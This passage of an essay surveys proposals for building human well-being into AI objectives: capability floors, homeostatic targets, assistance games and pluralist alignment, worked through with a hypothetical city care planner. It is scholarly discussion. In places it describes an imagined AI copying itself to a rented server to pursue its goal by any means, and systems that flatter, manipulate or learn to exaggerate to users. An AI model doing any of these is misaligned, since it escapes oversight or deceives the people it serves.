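A global inventory, *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*, lists 15 m² of living space and 2,084 kcal a day, so the Swiss minimum is a third higher for housing and almost a quarter higher for food. Part of the difference reflects Swiss conditions, but Millward-Hopkins and colleagues say their amounts also rest partly on normative assumptions. Needs vary within a country too. The Swiss model gives rural residents more than twice as much travel as urban ones, and according to the paper, older people may need warmer homes and people with a fast metabolism need more food. A fixed amount is a proxy for what a person needs, and Sen's objection to primary goods applies to it too.

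### What a floor changes in a plan

Suppose the planner looks after two residents. Vera lives in town, and Tom lives in the remote house. The planner predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well each of two plans would meet each resident's needs for food and company.

| | Vera's food | Vera's company | Tom's food | Tom's company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 27 |
| Plan B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 23 |

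If the objective is the sum of the four scores, the planner chooses plan A and Tom goes hungry. Changing the weights on food and company would not help, because both plans provide 12 points of food in total and plan A provides more company. To make plan B win, the city would have to count Tom's points more than three times as much as Vera's, and it would need a different figure for the next pair of residents. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* describes the general problem that a system with a single weighted sum tends to pursue whichever aim is easiest at the expense of the others.

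Now suppose the city requires a score of at least 5 on each need for each person. Plan A fails because Tom's food score is too low, and neither his score for company nor Vera's excellent meals can make up for it. The planner therefore chooses plan B. Vera loses six points and Tom gains two, so anyone who defends the minimum has to accept that meeting it can take more from other people than it gives to the person it protects.

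Critics object that a floor ignores inequality above it. With more carers, the planner might be able to give Vera 10 on both needs and Tom 5, or give both of them 7. Both plans meet the floor, so the floor gives no reason to prefer the equal one. A defender can reply that the floor covers only what nobody should go without, and that the city can adopt another rule for everything above it.

What happens above the floor sometimes affects whether people reach it, but this reply assumes it doesn't. London and Heidari point out that getting a job can depend on being able to afford the clothes employers expect. If everyone else starts dressing more expensively, an income that used to be enough no longer is. Inequality can also use up the resources the floor requires, a problem examined in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*. If the poorest people use half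 the average amount of energy, the average has to be twice the floor before they reach it.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that decent living in Switzerland will take 19.5 gigajoules of energy per person in 2050, about 23% of what the country would use in a net-zero scenario. In theory, its lowest consumers could have enough even if energy inequality grew. But the researchers consider the scenario's level of energy use likely to be unsustainable or unjust globally, so it doesn't show that everyone in the world could have enough with that much inequality.

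### Benefit and assistance

London and Heidari offer a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone, which combines a guaranteed minimum with protection for each person's own plans. Because they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties in automating the model, they do not currently intend anyone to do so. It is therefore a standard for people who design and judge AI systems.

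The model represents what a person can do and be as a bundle of functionings, $b$. The bundle depends on her resources $x$, her own characteristics $c$, the society she lives in $s$, and the way $f$ that she chooses to use her resources:

$$b = f(x;\, s, c)$$

To read the books she likes, for example, a resident needs good enough eyesight, the skill of reading, a library she can get to, and social norms that let her use it. $Q$ is the set of all the bundles she could choose. Some of these leave her at or above a minimum level $\theta$ of every basic capability, and they make up what London and Heidari call her real freedom:

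$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r(b) \ge \theta \,\}$$

Here $r(b)$ gives the level of each basic capability that comes with the bundle. Each capability must reach its own minimum, so a high level of one cannot make up for a low level of another.

The model also includes her values. A bundle is among her best available lives if no other bundle in $Q$ does at least as well on all her goals and better on at least one. The model keeps goals such as career and family on separate scales, so she can have several best lives with no ranking among them.

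An AI system may affect a person only if it meets two conditions. If she had any bundle above the floor before, she must still have at least one afterward. And for each of her best lives, she must still have an option that is at least as good by her own values. Neither condition forces her to live above the floor. If she is free to rest but prefers to work long hours, respect for her plans counts against making her stop.

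Both conditions forbid making people worse off, but neither requires a system to help anyone. A planner that had never sent carers to Tom could continue to send none without violating either condition. London and Heidari say that everyone is entitled to some option above the floor, but their minimum requirement for people who have none is only that a system should not further reduce those people's access to basic capabilities. A designer who wants to guarantee the floor has to also require the system to raise people to it.

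London and Heidari also distinguish assistance from benefit in general. A smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone gives her a new option, but it may make no difference to her basic capabilities or to anything she cares about. They call this a weak benefit. A system assists her when it improves her real freedom or helps her advance her own plans. Their formula for improving real freedom compares her new options above the floor with ones she already had there. As written, it does not cover someone who had none, although they describe lifting a person above a threshold as the most significant benefit.

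They argue that assistance has to do more than remove a deficit. Suppose Vera's daughter, worried about falls, installs a system that reports Vera's movements. Vera is now safe enough, but she values her privacy more than her safety, and she has lost the life she wanted most. A resident with early memory trouble may be above every minimum and still be unable to plan the dinners that matter most to her. A system that helps her shop and cook assists her even though she has no deficit to remove.

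The daughter's system can also illustrate the five moral failures described in the model. If the daughter acts for Vera's good without finding out what Vera values, that is unjustified paternalism. If she threatens to stop helping unless Vera accepts the system, that is coercion. If she hides how much the system records, that is deception. If the supplier keeps Vera using it for his own profit, whatever it does to her, that is exploitation. An unfair bargain can also be exploitative, even when she agrees to it with full information. Domination, the broadest failure, occurs when someone has enough power over Vera's information or circumstances to get her to choose what they want, regardless of her own values. London and Heidari suggest that the other four can be seen as forms of domination. Vera may stay above every minimum in some of these cases, and a floor that covered only food and safety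 would not rule those cases out.

London and Heidari think it is sometimes acceptable to override someone's choice. If a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, his friend may pull him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man is mistaken about a fact, there is no time to explain, and pulling him off does him little harm. An AI system will rarely have such good information about a person's values, so they want such interference to be rare. They accept, for example, software that a person installs to stop herself from sending messages when drunk.

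A floor is also a problem when somebody cannot reach it. No amount of care will give a person with advanced dementia the usual level of practical reason. A strict floor then rules out every plan, as the two-day rule does when too many carers are ill. If the planner must instead do all it can for people below the floor before anything else, it could assign every carer in the city to that one person for tiny improvements. London and Heidari let the minimum depend on a person's characteristics, so it is lower for someone whose disability makes the usual level impossible. This keeps the floor within reach, but it lowers the standard for some of the people who have least. It also gives a city that is short of carers a reason to classify residents as unable to reach the usual level when they could reach it with a lot of care.

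### Target ranges

Through homeostasis, living things keep their temperature, water and food within limits, and too little or too much of any of them does harm. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin modelled this in 2011 as reducing the gap between an animal's internal state and a stable one. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, thinks AI systems should have objectives of this kind. A target lets a system stop when it has enough, whereas maximizing a single quantity gives it a reason to go to extremes.

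Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built test environments in which an agent moves around a simple map and loses points if the food or water in its body is too low or too high. Eating more does not make up for thirst. In one environment the agent can also collect gold, which has no upper limit, but it has to do so without neglecting food or drink. These needs belong to the agent, as they do in *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), where the variables with a preferred range include a machine's energy, temperature and mechanical strain. To protect people, a designer would have to replace the machine's needs with human needs.

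A 2025 post by Pihlakas, *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential*, suggests a simple formula:

$$\text{Reward} = -\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i - \text{actual}_i)^2$$

Squaring the gaps penalizes one large gap more than several small ones that add up to the same total. With equal weights, missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16 points, while missing four targets by 1 each gives only 4. The earlier paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) bases its approach to balancing conflicting aims on loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain.

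The formula only penalizes a shortfall, so large enough gains elsewhere can still outweigh Tom's hunger. Suppose the city adds up the scores as before and subtracts the square of any shortfall below 5. Plan A loses 9 points for Tom's food and falls to 18, so plan B wins with 23. If plan A gave six other residents one more point each, it would win instead. Pihlakas accepts some such trade-offs. He describes most safety aims as soft constraints that become more binding as the gap grows, but he would treat some as hard constraints.

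A penalty works better than a strict floor when someone cannot reach the target. Suppose a resident is 4 points short on some need and an hour of care would bring her only 0.1 points closer. The hour would reduce the squared penalty from 16 to 15.21. If the same hour would close a 1-point gap for someone else, it would reduce the penalty by a whole point, so the planner helps the second person. The first resident still has a claim on the carers' time but cannot take up all of it, and she may get very little.

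A target range also has an upper end. If the city set the range for both needs at 5 to 8, plan A would lose another 5 points because Vera has too much food and too much company. An upper limit makes sense for calories or medicine, but Vera may love company, and a planner with this objective would cut her visits even if nobody else needed the carer. So a target range leaves the good life less open than a floor does. The city could avoid this by penalising only shortfalls, a variant that *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) covers along with the two-sided version. If shortfalls were its whole objective, the planner would still have nothing more to do once everyone had enough, which is the feature Pihlakas values.

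A commenter on Pihlakas's post doubts that a system with modest aims would stay modest. He imagines an AI with the goals of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and avoiding effort. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the second goal, and the copy would then guard the bin by any means. Pihlakas finds this plausible and replies that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. He adds that making such a copy would have a drawback for the original, which would be accountable for what the copy did. The exchange doesn't address whether trained systems, including language models, keep to their targets in practice.

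### Who draws the list

Nussbaum published a list of central capabilities, but Sen declined to fix one. He objected to a single, permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion, because the people concerned should have a say in what matters and may change their minds as they discuss it. He had no objection to listing capabilities for a particular purpose. Rao and Min report that Sen thought some basic capabilities, such as being well nourished or having shelter, may vary little between people, while others, such as taking part in community life without shame, depend heavily on the culture where a person lives.

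Nussbaum's approach also has merit because it protects minorities. On Ratti and Graves's reading, people can add to her ten capabilities but cannot remove any without violating human dignity. If most of the city's residents have families nearby, they might vote to drop company from the floor, which would hurt Tom.

Some researchers have let people draw up the list themselves. For the Individual Deprivation Measure, an index of poverty, researchers asked participants in several countries to rank what mattered to them, and then chose 15 dimensions. The United Kingdom's Minimum Income Standard also came out of public discussion. Rao and Min worry that people in a rich country will describe the comforts they are used to as needs. People who have adapted to having little may ask for too little.

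Rao and Min derive the basic needs from theory, some of the goods from evidence about what people choose around the world, and the rest from local discussion. Under this approach, the residents could decide which meals the planner provides but not whether the minimum includes nutrition. Sen's argument suggests that they should discuss that too, although few people would vote to leave it out. Decisions about things like company and travel are harder because how much is enough depends on how other people live.

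A list of basic needs also goes out of date. The Swiss inventory includes computers and data centres, which nobody would have listed in 1950. A single vote on the minimum would therefore not be enough.

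## Taking the content of well-being from people

A designer could also have the objective fix only how the system finds out what a good life is for the people it serves. Those people would then supply the content, in place of a list written by the designer. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defend a similar view of public policy, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that a government that wants to promote well-being should go by the values of the people its policies affect, whatever the true theory of well-being is.

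Suppose a resident called Arthur would rather his carer spent the hour on his racing pigeons than on cleaning his flat. A desire theorist could say that the pigeons make Arthur's life better because he wants them. Haybron and Tiberius don't need that claim, because an objective list theorist may think Arthur is wrong about what is good for him and still agree that the city should not overrule him about his own afternoon. Haybron and Tiberius are also concerned with what Arthur values, which is more lasting than his choices on a given day. A designer who accepts their argument still needs a way to find out what Arthur values, and the proposals for doing so differ in how much say they give him.

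### Learning a person's goals from what she does

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose Vera has a free afternoon and wants either to play chess at the club or to work in her garden. The assistant can drive her to the club or bring out her tools. The right choice is worth 10 points to each of them, and the wrong one is worth nothing. Based on past weeks, the assistant estimates a 60% chance that she wants chess. If it acts at once, it will choose chess and expect 6 points.

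It could instead wait until she puts out either her coat or her gardening gloves. Waiting costs 1 point, and 90% of the time she puts out the item that matches what she wants. If the gloves appear, the probability that she wants to garden is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

so the assistant brings out the tools. If the coat appears, it is 93% sure that she wants chess. By following her signal it chooses correctly 90% of the time and expects 9 − 1 = 8 points, so it waits. Vera gains from a correct choice too, which gives her a reason to leave the gloves where the assistant will see them.

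The assistant defers to Vera only because it is unsure what she wants. If it starts out more than 80% sure that she wants chess, it doesn't wait for a signal. If it starts out more than 90% sure, it drives her to the club even after seeing the gloves, because it concludes that she probably put them out by mistake.

This objective is open in content, since the reward could be for anything. But the designers supplied the two possible goals, the starting odds and the figure of 90%. Since many goals fit the same behaviour, Gabriel thinks it may be impossible to choose between them without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. If the designers had assumed that Vera puts out the wrong item 90% of the time, the gloves would have made the assistant 93% sure that she wanted chess. Her reaction when they reach the club might correct this, but the assistant would have to interpret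 that too.

Even a correct inference about what people want may be a poor guide. People rarely face emergencies, so their past choices give little evidence of what they would want in one. They choose things that harm them because they are addicted or don't know better. Some also want to control how other people live. If a resident wants the carers to stop visiting a neighbour he dislikes, giving him more information may not change his mind. Gabriel concludes that even with exact information about what people want, designers would have to limit what the system does for them on grounds other than their preferences.

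### Learning the concept from what everyone says

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, considers taking the content from human language. He imagines a future system with a world model and a separate component that gives each of the system's thoughts a value. These values determine what the system is motivated to do. A system that had learned from enough human language would have some concept of "human flourishing", because it would need one to understand people who use the phrase. Engineers would find the internal activity corresponding to this concept and set its value very high, perhaps with everything else at zero. The system would then give a high value to plans that involved human flourishing.

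Byrnes compares this to a person who hears someone they revere say that the moon is wonderful. The moon is neither an action nor an outcome, so it hardly makes sense to call it good, but the person may still start collecting moon-themed cards, volunteer as an astronaut and oppose anyone who wants to blow the moon up. Byrnes hopes the system would similarly object to the end of human flourishing.

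The designers don't have to define human flourishing, but nobody else gets to define it either, because its content is whatever the system came to associate with the phrase. Byrnes describes these associations as not terribly coherent and says he doesn't know what the system would do. The engineers might mistakenly pick out the concept of a person saying "human flourishing". The system might also stop people from changing themselves with technology, because the result would no longer look like *human* flourishing.

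He also worries about how the concept might change as the system learns more and considers plans unlike anything it has seen. In most descriptions of a good old age, for example, people are comfortable and independent. If the system found a way to make everyone very comfortable but wholly dependent, it would have to decide whether comfort or independence mattered more. Byrnes's plan gives people no control over how it would make that decision.

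Byrnes has since become more pessimistic. People judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to them to extend sensibly to new cases. A system with the concept but without those reactions could make mistakes that people would find obvious. Others reply that language models already judge unfamiliar cases rather well. Byrnes answers that these cases are familiar to the models, which have learned from a great deal of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Testing which side is right is hard because any case a tester thinks of may resemble something in the training data.

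### Agreeing on fair principles

An assistant that infers what people want can serve them without consulting them. Gabriel would give people a say in the principles an AI system follows. He thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that the system should follow a person's directions within the limits of those principles. The principles would determine how much Arthur's wishes count when they conflict with someone else's claim to the carer's time, but would leave him to decide whether to keep pigeons.

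Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. The first looks for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he sees them as part of a contract between citizens and the state. But rights against being harmed, which have wide support, leave many decisions open, and fewer people accept the rights to goods and services that would give a designer more guidance.

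Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to leave opportunities for human control, because they would know they had lives of their own to lead. They might also insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people. This agreement is hypothetical, so somebody has to work out what people would choose, and nobody has consented to it.

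The third approach is to let people discuss and vote. Gabriel mentions Mahendra Prasad's proposal that a system's fundamental goals should need stronger endorsement than its detailed rules. Voting produces real endorsement, at least from the majority, but social choice theorems show that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a few mild conditions at once.

There is little sign of a worldwide consensus yet. In the survey by Jobin and colleagues, the largest share of AI ethics documents came from private companies, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. His proposal therefore depends on people being able to revise the principles after agreeing on them.

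### Negotiated norms and richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would choose standards to suit a system's social role, so the people with a stake in a tutor would negotiate different standards from the people with a stake in a care planner. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive Alignment* that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI companies already rely on such standards without saying so. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training judge whether the answers are helpful and harmless, not whether they match what the raters personally want.

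The parties negotiating the care planner's standards might be residents, their families, the carers and the city. They could agree that looking after animals is not part of a care visit, even though help with the pigeons would matter more to Arthur than anything else the carer could do. Negotiated standards protect the carers, but they give Arthur less control over his own care than Haybron and Tiberius's argument seems to support.

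Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want systems to record why people care about things, which a ranking of preferences leaves out. If a man puts his career before his relationships, his choices look the same whether he is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists have tried to correct preferences by ignoring choices people make when addicted or poorly informed, but Edelman and colleagues object that the ranking cannot show which choices to ignore. They also criticise the common practice of writing principles in ordinary language and leaving a model to interpret them. A model that follows a vague rule against offensive language might ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur.

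Their alternative, which they call thick models of value, is a set of structured representations that limit what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. With such a model, an assistant might infer that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

They want companies and governments to use these models too, because an institution can lose information that an AI system has recorded correctly. A user's desire for connection may become "daily active users" at the platform company, "ad impressions" for its advertisers and "quarterly revenue" in the markets. An assistant that understands the user perfectly will not help much if the company looks only at revenue.

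Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The comparison with grammar may make them sound more neutral than they are, because they have to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. Arthur bets on his pigeons every week with his brother, which could be an addiction, a taste or part of how the two stay close. The assistant can ask him which it is. If his answer settles the matter, the model will miss any addiction that people are willing to defend. If the system can overrule his answer, its designers have given it some authority to decide what is valuable in his life.

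### Flourishing that people define for themselves

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that most alignment research tries to prevent harm and that this is not enough. They picture a system's possible behaviour as a landscape with several attractors, which are patterns the system tends to settle into. Some are bad, such as manipulating or flattering users. Safety training steers the system away from the bad attractors but gives it no further direction, so it can end up anywhere in a large region they call "not-unsafe". The care planner could obey every safety rule and still arrange a week that none of the residents likes.

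They would add positive attractors, meaning stable patterns of behaviour that support flourishing. They compare this to the way doctors promote health as well as treat disease, and to the rise of positive psychology in a field that had mostly studied mental illness. They also suggest that a positive aim might prevent problems like flattery, which developers now tackle one at a time. They base this suggestion on an analogy with studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms.

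Someone who wants only a floor could answer that people should decide for themselves what happens in the "not-unsafe" region, so a system without a positive aim is doing what it should. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that people should decide, but reply that a person may want help with what she has decided. They distinguish consented guidance from imposition. If Vera has had a hip operation and tells her assistant to argue with her whenever she tries to skip her exercises, the assistant is giving consented guidance. The same arguments would be an imposition if the city had set the assistant to make them because it thought she needed it. Users must also be able to choose a system that only follows instructions.

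The distinction is less clear if Vera tells the assistant one cold morning to leave her alone. She had asked it to resist such instructions, but she may have changed her mind. Laukkonen and colleagues ask when a system may resist a person's short-term preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, but leave the question open. A designer could let her cancel the arrangement at once, or only after a day's delay. Either rule gives one of her instructions more authority than the other.

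The technical proposals cover every stage of a model's development. Developers would add examples of good conduct from many cultures to the training data. They would also give each trait, such as honesty, its own reward, so that a single score does not hide conflicts between traits. A model's memory would distinguish a user's long-term projects from passing impulses. Researchers would follow users over time to see whether they become more capable or more dependent on the system.

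The institutional proposals would spread control over values among many groups. Randomly selected assemblies could state where their members disagree, without having to reach a majority view. Communities could write their own norms as add-ons to a general model, and members would be free to leave or make their own versions. A parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. Governments could set broad goals and license private regulators to check whether systems meet them.

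Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that developers and governments have tried few such institutions at scale. Most of the work so far has been on getting different views into a model.

| Proposal | Progress so far |
|---|---|
| Write a model's principles with the public | The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,000 people to draft principles, and the AI company Anthropic used them to fine-tune a model. It showed less social bias and did equally well on benchmarks |
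| Revise a company's rules after consulting the public | OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave |
| Steer a model towards a group's views | Researchers did this by giving the model people's social and demographic backgrounds, but the effect is limited in practice |
| Connect small community models to a general model | Researchers have built a system of this kind, called Modular Pluralism |
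| Let communities write their own content rules | A small model called CoPE can apply custom rules |
| Use memory and training data to support flourishing | Mostly proposed |
| Alignment marketplaces, licensed regulators and assemblies that shape a community's own norms | Proposed |

The experiment with public principles shows that people outside a company can help write a model's rules without making it perform worse. It did not measure whether the model helped anyone live better by their own standards. OpenAI also made the final decisions, and it rejected some of the public's suggestions, such as custom political content, because of the risks. Ordinary training may undermine these efforts. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) found that standard alignment methods made models' answers less varied and less like the range of answers people give.

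It is also unclear who the author is when one person chooses a system for another. The parent who buys the homeschooling package has consented to its idea of flourishing, but the child who learns from it has not. Laukkonen and colleagues list parents among the customers without discussing this problem.

### When people have learned to want little

Sen's worry about people who stop wanting what they cannot have applies here too. Philosophers call their preferences adaptive. Suppose a resident called Elsie grew up in a home where girls learned not to ask for anything, and she now turns down outings and tells the city she needs nothing.

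Every version of the view has trouble with Elsie. An assistant that watches what she does will infer that she likes staying at home. If a researcher asks about her values, she will say she doesn't want to be a burden. She will agree with everyone else at a meeting to negotiate standards, and she will not ask an assistant to help her flourish. The planner can then give her very little and record that it has respected her wishes. An AI system that also influences what she wants could make this worse.

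One reply is that the system should go by what Elsie would want if she were well informed. But she may know all about the outings and still think they are for other people. Edelman and colleagues would distinguish a change of values that a person endorses on reflection from one that results from pressure or manipulation. That distinction works for someone who comes to regret a habit, but Elsie would reflect with the values she grew up with and might endorse them.

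A more practical reply is that the planner could arrange for Elsie to visit the chess club for a month, if she is willing, and then ask whether she wants to continue. She would be judging something she had tried, and nobody would have told her that her life was going badly. But the city cannot offer her every activity, so someone has to decide which ones she should not miss.

Haybron and Tiberius's position also suggests a defence of taking Elsie at her word. Many people want little without having been deprived, and an official who treats their modest wishes as a sign of deprivation insults them. A nun who owns almost nothing may give the planner the same answers as Elsie. The planner may not be able to tell them apart by how they came to hold their values, since the nun could also have grown up in a home where nobody asked for much. The planner needs a view about what people need in order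 to say that Elsie missed something she should have had and the nun did not.

The best response is probably to add a floor to this approach. The planner would offer food, company and a way to get out of the house to everyone, including people who have not asked, and would go by each person's own values for the rest. Elsie could still refuse. The designer would have to take a position on what people need, but only to decide what to offer.

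### Choosing the procedure

Critics can also object that taking the content of well-being from people only moves the value judgement to the choice of procedure. Suppose the city wants to know what Tom, in the remote house, would like. The planner observes that he eats alone every evening, so he seems to like solitude. On a questionnaire, he asks for more visits. After an afternoon's discussion with other residents, he says he would rather have a lift into town. The city has to decide which of these counts, and it can't do that by collecting more data of the same kinds.

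Gabriel makes the same point about systems that learn values from people. Designers still have to decide whose behaviour the system learns from and whether to leave out people who behave in clearly unethical ways. Edelman and colleagues add that nobody can ask about every possible comparison, so even choosing the questions takes some idea of what values are. A researcher might test whether people value integrity by asking if they would tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, but only a researcher who already understood integrity would think to ask that.

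Supporters can accept all this. Laukkonen and colleagues say that there is no "view from nowhere" and that any choice of aims for AI will seem harmful to some people. The defence is that people can agree more easily on who should decide than on how to live. Arthur and the nun are unlikely to agree on what makes a good day, but each could accept that the other should choose for themselves. If the people affected can also change the procedure, they can correct some of its mistakes.

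Not everyone will accept even this much. A son who believes that the family's elders should decide how his mother spends her last years will not see a system that asks her as neutral. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that some traditions put collective stability or institutional authority above individual choice, but they still want AI anchored to liberty and pluralism. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values that the Communist Party sets.

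A procedure that starts from each person's own values can partly accommodate people who would rather follow an authority. If the nun wants her order to decide how she lives, she can tell the planner to take its instructions from the order. But the son wants to hand over his mother's decisions rather than his own, and the planner cannot do that unless she agrees.

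## Two rejections of the aim: state a theory openly, or keep well-being out of the objective

If every procedure for finding out what people value depends on somebody's judgement, a designer might stop trying to avoid judgements about the good and openly defend one. Kazeev and Phan take this view, as do Ruan and colleagues, though the two groups defend very different standards. Other writers conclude instead that an AI system should not try to bring about anyone's well-being, even if its designers have the right theory of it.

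### Choosing a standard and defending it

Companies already build a standard into their chatbots by training them on human ratings. Raters compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In a position paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kazeev and Phan point out that the model ends up reflecting the preferences of whichever raters the budget covered. Nobody has written these preferences down, so others can't easily object to them.

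Kazeev and Phan don't think a company would improve its model by choosing raters more fairly to make it more representative. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Designers who want a model to reflect local values must either let it endorse such practices where most people accept them or overrule the majority.

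Kazeev and Phan don't blame the people who hold these values. Where jobs go to people with connections, a mother would put her son at a disadvantage by telling him to rely on the application form, so she teaches him to use connections. When enough families do the same, nobody has a reason to trust the form, even though most of them may want a fairer system. An assistant that gave each family good advice about local practice would help keep the unfair system going.

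Kazeev and Phan defend a standard that makes competence the objective, constrained by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They chose these four because testers can check each against something other than people's approval.

| Commitment | What testers would check it against |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Forecasting scores, and tests of whether events the model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time |
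| Competence | Outcomes that someone chose in advance, such as whether a business survives |
| Honesty | The probabilities inside the model, which should match the confidence it expresses |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and to everyone, whatever a particular law requires |

An assistant can follow local customs in much else, for example by giving different advice about old age to a family that expects children to look after their parents. Kazeev and Phan compare their four commitments to Rawls's primary goods, because they think people need accurate information and predictable rules to succeed at almost anything.

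Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint because lies can benefit people. A patient who is overconfident in a treatment is more likely to keep taking it, so a system that learned only from patients' health would learn to exaggerate. They want the system to behave like an honest clinician, who can choose how and when to give bad news but cannot make up good news. They are less strict about helping users persuade other people. An assistant may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. They admit that users would abandon an assistant with a much higher standard.

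The four commitments seem to exclude less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They say the commitments keep an AI system from endorsing domestic violence, among other things. But parents may legally hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so lawfulness doesn't keep a system from endorsing it there. If a parent asks, accuracy requires an assistant to describe the evidence that hitting harms children. Competence depends on the outcome, and Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, so for a parent who wants obedience, the outcome that counts is obedience. To count the child's health as well, a designer needs a view about whose well-being matters, and none of the four commitments supplies one.

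The city has the same problem. If it asks for the cheapest lawful schedule, the planner can report its effects truthfully, obey the law, and still never send anyone to Tom.

### Making flourishing the criterion

Ruan and colleagues would put well-being itself into the standard. They define flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the surroundings in which that person lives. They divide it into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. A score $F$ adds up the dimensions, with weights that sum to 1. For a system that now maximises profit, engagement or output, which they call $\Pi$, they propose a new objective:

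$$R = \alpha \Pi + \beta F$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. As AI makes goods more abundant, $\beta$ would approach 1 and flourishing would become the main aim.

Like any weighted sum, this one can hide a loss in one place behind a gain in another, so Ruan and colleagues set further conditions for approving or expanding a use of AI:

- Flourishing as a whole must rise, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
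- No important dimension may fall below a threshold agreed beforehand.
- No group that the system substantially affects may suffer an unacceptable loss.
- The result must hold up under different weights, measures and time horizons.
- No feasible alternative may do better.

In one hypothetical case, a firm brings AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business review would call this a success. The proposed conditions would require the firm to redesign the system before expanding it, perhaps by retraining workers or sharing the gains with them.

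With these conditions, the proposal looks more like a test that people apply to AI systems than an objective built into them. Ruan and colleagues call flourishing a "governing objective function" for AI, but they say their framework is not a ready-made reward function. They have not yet calibrated the weights or run a field trial.

Writing a theory out in this much detail also shows where people might disagree with it. The suggested indicators of relational well-being include divorce rates and birth rates, and those of spiritual well-being include the share of people who practise mindfulness. A nun would presumably raise the spiritual figures but lower the birth rate. A woman who divorced a violent husband would worsen her city's figures for relational well-being. Ruan and colleagues say that the indicators are only examples and need interpreting in context, but interpreting them requires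 already knowing which divorces are good.

Philosophers in the natural-law tradition, which draws on Thomas Aquinas, would base the standard on facts about human nature. A heart that fails to pump blood is defective whether or not anyone minds, and they think a human life can likewise go badly by a standard nobody chose. A designer would then look to biology, psychology and history to find out what people need. This is plausible for Tom's food but gives less guidance about the nun, who has given up marriage and children for prayer. A natural-law theorist can reply that human nature includes more capacities than anyone can develop. But if human nature allows for many kinds of life, the planner can't use facts about it to decide whether to spend its last free hour on a resident's health or on getting her to church.

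### Disagreement, error and lock-in

Rawls's point that reasonable people disagree about how to live applies to each of these standards. Ruan and colleagues reply with survey research that found people in almost every culture studied value happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. That makes the list less controversial but doesn't settle how much weight each item should get, so they would have the people affected help set the weights and thresholds. Their stated theory therefore relies on the kind of procedure it was supposed to replace.

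Kazeev and Phan rely less on agreement. They suspect that letting people with bad values negotiate the standards will only make those values look legitimate. They accept that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but argue that its origin matters less than the kind of target it sets. Claims about vaccines can be checked against reality, whereas a designer who wants a model to have the right view of gender roles can only add up opinions. A critic could accept this distinction and still ask why a system should give priority to whatever testers can check. Kazeev and Phan answer that people who work on AI alignment already do so, but those people are a tiny fraction of everyone the systems affect.

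Experts can also be wrong about what is good for people. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a system built in 1970 to promote mental health as psychiatrists defined it would have tried to cure gay people of an illness they did not have. Defenders of a stated theory can reply that calling this an error assumes there was a fact to be wrong about, and that critics could attack the classification because psychiatrists had published it. Both replies seem right, but gay activists still had to campaign for the change, so publishing a theory helps only if the people it misdescribes have some way to overturn it.

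To avoid locking in mistakes, Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of their floor with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They don't think this needs a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern such standards in practice. The people affected could object, but somebody else would decide whether they were right. In Kazeev and Phan's favour, a system trained on preferences can also lock in existing practices. The assistant that teaches every family to use its connections helps preserve a practice that many of those families would like to end.

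### Flourishing as an activity

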